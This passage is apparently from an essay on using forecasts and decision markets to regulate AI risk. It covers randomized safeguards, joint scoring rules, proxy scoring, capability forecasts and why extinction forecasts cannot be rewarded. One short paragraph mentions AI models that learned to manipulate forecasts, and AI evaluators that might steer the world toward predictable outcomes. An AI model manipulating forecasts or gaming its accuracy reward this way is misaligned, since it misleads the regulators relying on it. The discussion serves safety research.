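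Dynomight proves that no payout rule will make people bet their true beliefs if the market cancels bets whenever the price is too low. A forecaster of AI risk would often gain by steering the regulator towards strong safeguards, because these make harm rare, and rare outcomes are easy to predict.

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts if every option, even the worst, has some chance of being chosen. They compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be marked. Similarly, the decision-maker divides each forecaster's score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken. If that probability was 1%, the score is multiplied by 100.

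Randomly skipping safeguards is unacceptable when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose again that safeguards cut the risk from 20% to 2%, that they cost $2 billion, and that the harm would cost $500 billion. A regulator that randomly skipped them for 5% of dangerous models would add 0.05 × 0.18 × $500 billion = $4.5 billion of expected harm per model, more than twice what the safeguards cost. Skipping them one time in a thousand would add only $90 million, but forecasters would wait through about a thousand models for one that tested their warnings, and their score on that one would be multiplied by a thousand. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that small probabilities make rewards very erratic and leave the decision-maker exposed to large losses. A regulator probably wouldn't go through with it anyway, because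 no official would want to explain after a disaster that the safeguards had been skipped at random.

A milder version, which Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. An AI regulator could likewise impose safeguards on a random 5% of the models that forecasters consider safe. This would cost money but endanger nobody, and it would help show what safeguards do for low-risk models. It wouldn't show what happens when dangerous models lack safeguards, the case where forecasts matter most.

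Randomness may be unnecessary if there are several forecasters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) scores each one by their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose two forecasters estimate the harm with and without safeguards, and one exaggerates the harm without them so that the regulator adds them. Both forecasters are then scored on the same easy question, how much harm occurs with safeguards, so the exaggeration gives neither an advantage. Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters scored this way, the decision-maker can always take the best option, and that no other kind of scoring makes this possible.

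The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but people who forecast AI risk disagree by factors of a hundred or more. Forecasters could also steer the decision by colluding. Hudson has tested the method only in a toy environment, where it reduced manipulation by AI models that had already learned to manipulate. The method may matter most for AI evaluators, because one trained for accuracy might learn to favor whatever makes the world easier to predict.

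### Forecasting the capability instead

The hypothetical commitment for the weapons adviser avoids most of these problems because the forecast is about the result of a laboratory trial. The trial uses the developer's best model with its refusals removed, so new filters and better security don't change how many novices succeed. A forecast of 24% can therefore trigger the safeguards and still be accurate, and it can still be checked against the trial's result.

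But if the forecast triggered a pause in development, the developer's best model next November might still be the one it has today. The 24% could then fall to 5%, and the forecast would be self-defeating, just as a forecast of harm is when people act on it and prevent the harm. Capability forecasts are therefore much better triggers for filters, security and testing than for a pause.

Wang and Pfeiffer's mechanisms use a similar idea. They score forecasters on an observable proxy that is correlated with how good each option is, so the scores don't depend on what the decision-maker does. In the simplest version, forecasters predict private evidence that the decision-maker already has. A regulator could run an unpublished test of a model, pay the panel for predicting the result accurately, and then use both the result and the predictions to decide. This lets the regulator score the forecasters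 without leaving a dangerous model unprotected.

The weakness of scoring forecasts on a proxy is that the proxy can be a poor guide to harm, as the written virology test was before the novice trial. A panel paid for accurate forecasts of that test's results would have misled the regulator about harm even when its forecasts were right.

Somebody also has to estimate how much harm the capability would cause with and without safeguards. Bernanke and Woodford wanted central banks to have their own model for this part of the problem. A regulator can measure some of this safely by experiment, for example by giving novices the same harmless task and randomly assigning them a filtered or an unfiltered model. Random assignment yields a causal estimate and is routine in a trial, though it would be reckless to decide at random whether to release a model. The number of would-be attackers would still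 be a matter of judgement.

### Who collects on a forecast of extinction?

Rewards for accuracy don't work for forecasts of human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worth nothing to its owner, because either it doesn't pay or nobody is left to spend the dollar. A trader who thinks extinction is 10% likely has no reason to pay anything for it, and anyone who can sell it makes a safe profit, so the market price would be near zero whatever traders believed. Brier scores fail too, because nobody would be left to penalize a forecast of 0%. The problem is weaker for smaller catastrophes, but a disaster that kills millions may still close the exchange or make the winnings worth much less.

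People who disagree about extinction can still bet if the sceptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so it is a poor way to estimate the probability of extinction. Many people borrow at higher rates on their credit cards for ordinary reasons, and a lender may charge more because the borrower might not repay.

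The main alternative is to score forecasters against one another, which can be done in two ways. Hudson's method compares their accuracy, so it needs an observed outcome, and nobody would be left to record one after extinction. Peer prediction, the kind of method Trout would use to survey experts, pays people based on how their answers compare with other people's, so it doesn't need an outcome.

Panel members who are paid for agreeing can agree perfectly without thinking, by all answering 1% every time. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a correction in which people answer many similar questions and are penalized for agreeing regardless of the question. This could work for restaurant reviews, but few questions are similar to whether AI will cause human extinction, and panel members who talk to each other can still coordinate their answers.

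A newer design, the self-resolving market, pays traders according to a later trader's forecast rather than the event's outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that traders in such markets report truthfully only if they have a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. People who forecast AI catastrophes probably don't have one, given how widely even the best forecasters in the novice trial disagreed about a large outbreak. A trader who believed the risk was 10%, but expected the later trader to say 0.1%, would earn more by saying something close to 0.1%.

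A regulator could pay forecasters for accuracy on capabilities and smaller incidents, then pay the most accurate ones a flat fee to forecast extinction risk. They would have no financial reason to lie about that risk, but also none to think hard about it.
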